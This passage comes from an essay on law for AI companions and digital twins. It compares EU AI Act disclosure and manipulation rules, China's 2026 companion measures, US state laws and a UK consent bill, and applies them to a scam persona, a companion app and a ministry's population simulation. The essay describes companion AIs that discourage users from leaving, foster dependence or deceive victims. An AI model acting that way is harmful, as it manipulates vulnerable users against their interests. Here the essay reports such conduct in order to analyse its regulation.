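Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design systems that talk with people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers must also mark synthetic text, audio and images in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

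The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this delay did not affect the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes. The Commission has published guidelines on the Article 50 duties, and a voluntary code covers marking, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

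Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act uses the lower figure, so an AI companion start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

The duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot is easy to meet, because one clear notice in the first conversation is enough, even if the user keeps talking with the same character for a year. Deployers' duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who clones a friend's voice for a private joke does not have to disclose it.

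### Rules about the relationship itself

China goes further and regulates the emotional relationship between a user and a simulated person. After a draft in December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued final measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the measures, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

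The rules exempt customer service, work assistants, education and research only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A homework tutor that also acts as a pupil's best friend could therefore fall under the rules.

Providers have many duties, including these:

- They must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, repeat this in a pop-up if a user seems dependent, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
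- They must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct this by carrying on the conversation.
- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.
- They must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a major financial loss.
- They must send the authorities a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

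Providers also may not indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that damage their rights and interests. They may not make replacing human company a goal of the service. These bans are broader than Article 5 of the EU's Act because they do not require significant harm.

*China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. That answer may exaggerate what they do in practice, but it explains why the rules are strictest for children.

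Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order changes and suspend new registrations. For serious cases they can close the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. These fines are very small for a large company, so the power to close a service matters much more.

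China's measures on AI companions had a large effect before the authorities punished anyone under them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing characters created by users. Tencent also closed its companion service. The measures don't forbid companions for adults, so the companies gave up more than they had to. They may have found it too hard to vouch for characters that users had designed.

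The shutdowns hurt some of the people the rules were meant to protect. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes 24-year-old Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Other users tried to revive their companions by loading old conversations into different apps. ByteDance pointed its users to another of its apps, made only for such characters. The law professor Angela Zhang doubts that the rules will hold the industry back much.

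Two American states have milder laws. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's, SB 243, since January 2026. As enacted, both require companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and again every three hours, that the companion is not human. California requires a notice if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the companion is human, and a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, while Californians who suffer an injury can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Neither law forbids companions from pleading with users who want to leave.

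Older laws can also apply to companion apps. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages, violations it could establish without showing that anyone had become dependent on the app.

### The consent of the person being copied

Chi Onwurah, a British member of Parliament, has proposed the law that most directly addresses digital twins. Her bill, described in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, would ban making a digital twin of someone without their explicit consent. She planned to introduce it in the House of Commons on 9 September 2026. She argues that technology companies already build such models from people's purchases, friendships and viewing habits, and use them to predict behaviour and target advertising.

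She provisionally defines a digital twin as a digital replica or representation of an individual, created to simulate human appearance, cognitive performance or both. It must also have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. Under her bill, children under 13 could not consent. Exemptions would include educational research and copies of people who have died, so the bill would not cover the simulated dead relatives that worry Anil Seth. Her description includes no penalty. She chose the ten-minute rule, which lets backbench MPs introduce a bill with a short speech. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

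Several existing laws protect a person's face and voice but not their predicted opinions. Onwurah reports that Denmark has given citizens ownership rights over their face, voice and body, and that platforms may be fined if they fail to act on requests to remove fakes. She also reports that French criminal law forbids publishing AI-made deepfakes that identify someone without their consent. Tennessee's ELVIS Act treats a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness as property that passes to their heirs. It also applies to companies whose tools mainly serve to produce unauthorised copies. The NO FAKES Act, proposed in Congress, would create a similar federal right.

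China may add its own consent rule. A separate draft on "digital virtual humans" would require companies to get a person's specific consent before using sensitive information to model them, and would require deletion if the person withdrew consent. The public consultation closed on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*.

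The EU has added a narrower ban to Article 5 on AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system meant to make such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability, according to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

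That approach accepts much of the inseparability claim. Legislators assumed that a good image generator would be able to make such pictures, and made the developer responsible for preventing it. They could do so because software can often recognise a sexual picture, but a filter for manipulation would be harder to build.

Regulators have also penalized people for using a fake voice on grounds other than lack of consent. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant who had President Biden's voice imitated in the New Hampshire calls, because the calls displayed a false caller ID number.

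### Three test cases

The table shows how the main rules apply to a scam persona run from abroad, a companion app that discourages users from leaving, and a government's private simulation of a minority group.

| Rule | Scam persona | Companion app | Private simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Applies, but hard to enforce | Applies if significant harm is likely | Probably does not apply |
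| EU duty to reveal an AI | Applies, but hard to enforce | A clear notice is enough | Does not apply |
| China's measures | Probably do not reach foreign providers | Forbid obstructing a user who wants to leave | Do not apply |
| California and New York | Hard to enforce | Require notices and a suicide procedure | Do not apply |
| Onwurah's bill | Applies if the persona copies a real person | Applies if the companion copies a real person | Applies only to copies of individuals |

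Suppose a gang in Myanmar uses an open model to play a loving partner to a widow in Lyon, who then sends the gang her savings. The AI Act covers operators outside the EU if people in the EU receive the system's output, and its exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Articles 5 and 50. The gang breaks the Article 5 ban on manipulation because it deceives her on purpose and causes her significant harm. But the ban adds little here, because the gang was already committing fraud and a fine based on turnover will not deter criminals whom the authorities cannot find.

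The law can do more through companies within its reach. A developer can close the gang's account if the gang uses a commercial model, and a bank can stop the transfer. Under China's duty to intervene over major financial losses, the provider of a law-abiding companion app might also have to step in if a victim told the app about an "investment" that a new friend had recommended.

Suppose an app sold in Europe answers each "goodnight" by telling an adult user how lonely it will be without him. China's rule against obstructing a user's exit was written for this situation. In the EU, the company can satisfy Article 50 of the AI Act by saying clearly that the companion is an AI. To use the Act's ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that staying longer caused significant harm, or was likely to. De Freitas and colleagues found that such replies prolong conversations, but that is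 not enough by itself. The case would be stronger if the user were a child, or if he had lost his job after months of sleepless nights. The Act leaves ordinary consumer law in place, which may be the easier route.

Suppose a European interior ministry uses its own records to simulate how undocumented families respond to raids, then picks the strategy they are least able to avoid. Nobody talks with the simulation, so there is nobody to notify. It compares policies without scoring any person or group, and it does not predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The ban on manipulation concerns techniques that impair people's decisions, but a raid works by force.

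The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in policing and migration, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they probably would not cover a simulation of a whole population, because the migration entries on the high-risk list mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as asylum claims. If the ministry used the system exclusively for national security, the Act would not apply. Data-protection law would still limit what the ministry could do with records of identifiable people, but it would be less restrictive once the ministry had turned those records into anonymous statistics. Onwurah's bill would help only if the ministry copied real individuals.

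These laws do not cover a ministry that simulates a population, although the ministry has more power over the people it simulates than any scammer or app company. Luo and colleagues designed preconditions for such simulations, but a ministry can ignore them. Legislators could require that population simulations be documented and assessed by adding them to the high-risk list, but the exemption for national security would remain.

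### Objections to the rules

Critics say some of the rules are vague. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, that China's measures need better definitions and do not make clear which companies they bind. For instance, a developer may supply a model to another company that turns it into a companion, and Dong and Wang want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also think the measures' test of who is vulnerable is too simple and should take users' mental condition into account. The shutdowns suggest that when rules are vague, a company may drop a lawful service because it is unsure of the limits.

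Some companies warn that rigid rules would impede innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Exact requirements are also easier for companies to meet without changing their products much. For example, an app can show a reminder every two hours and still be just as hard to leave between reminders.

Onwurah's definition may be too broad, the opposite problem from the AI Act's ban on manipulation. If a representation of someone's preferences is enough to count as a twin, an online shop might need explicit consent before predicting what a customer will buy next. She wants to cover the profiles behind targeted advertising, but the bill would need to distinguish more clearly between a twin and a list of recommendations.

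A more serious objection is that such laws can restrict free expression. China's measures ban emotional manipulation, but they also ban content that goes against "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for unapproved accounts of the Communist Party's past. AI companions therefore cannot discuss these subjects freely. Some Chinese users also suspect the government of using the measures to push women towards marriage and children. ABC News quotes a 22-year-old designer who holds this view, but offers no evidence for it beyond the government's wish for more births.

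Laws on likeness can also stifle satire, since a politician could use a consent rule to suppress an unflattering imitation. Under the EU's rule on deepfakes, an evidently satirical or artistic work needs only a notice that does not spoil it. Onwurah gives research and the dead as examples of exemptions but does not mention satire.

The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as testing before release, so a laboratory may build a manipulative model to study it. But the testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A team that put a commercial model on a European forum without telling anyone, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, could not count on either exemption.

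The harder cases involve willing participants. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human, because knowing might have changed their responses. The legality of a similar study in the EU might depend on whether a chatbot built on a commercial model counts as "specifically developed" for research. Onwurah's bill would be similarly hard to apply to the work of Fan and colleagues, who built twins of 500 people from their film ratings. Asking every user of a film site for explicit consent would be impractical, and an exemption for "educational research" might not cover a company that did the same work.
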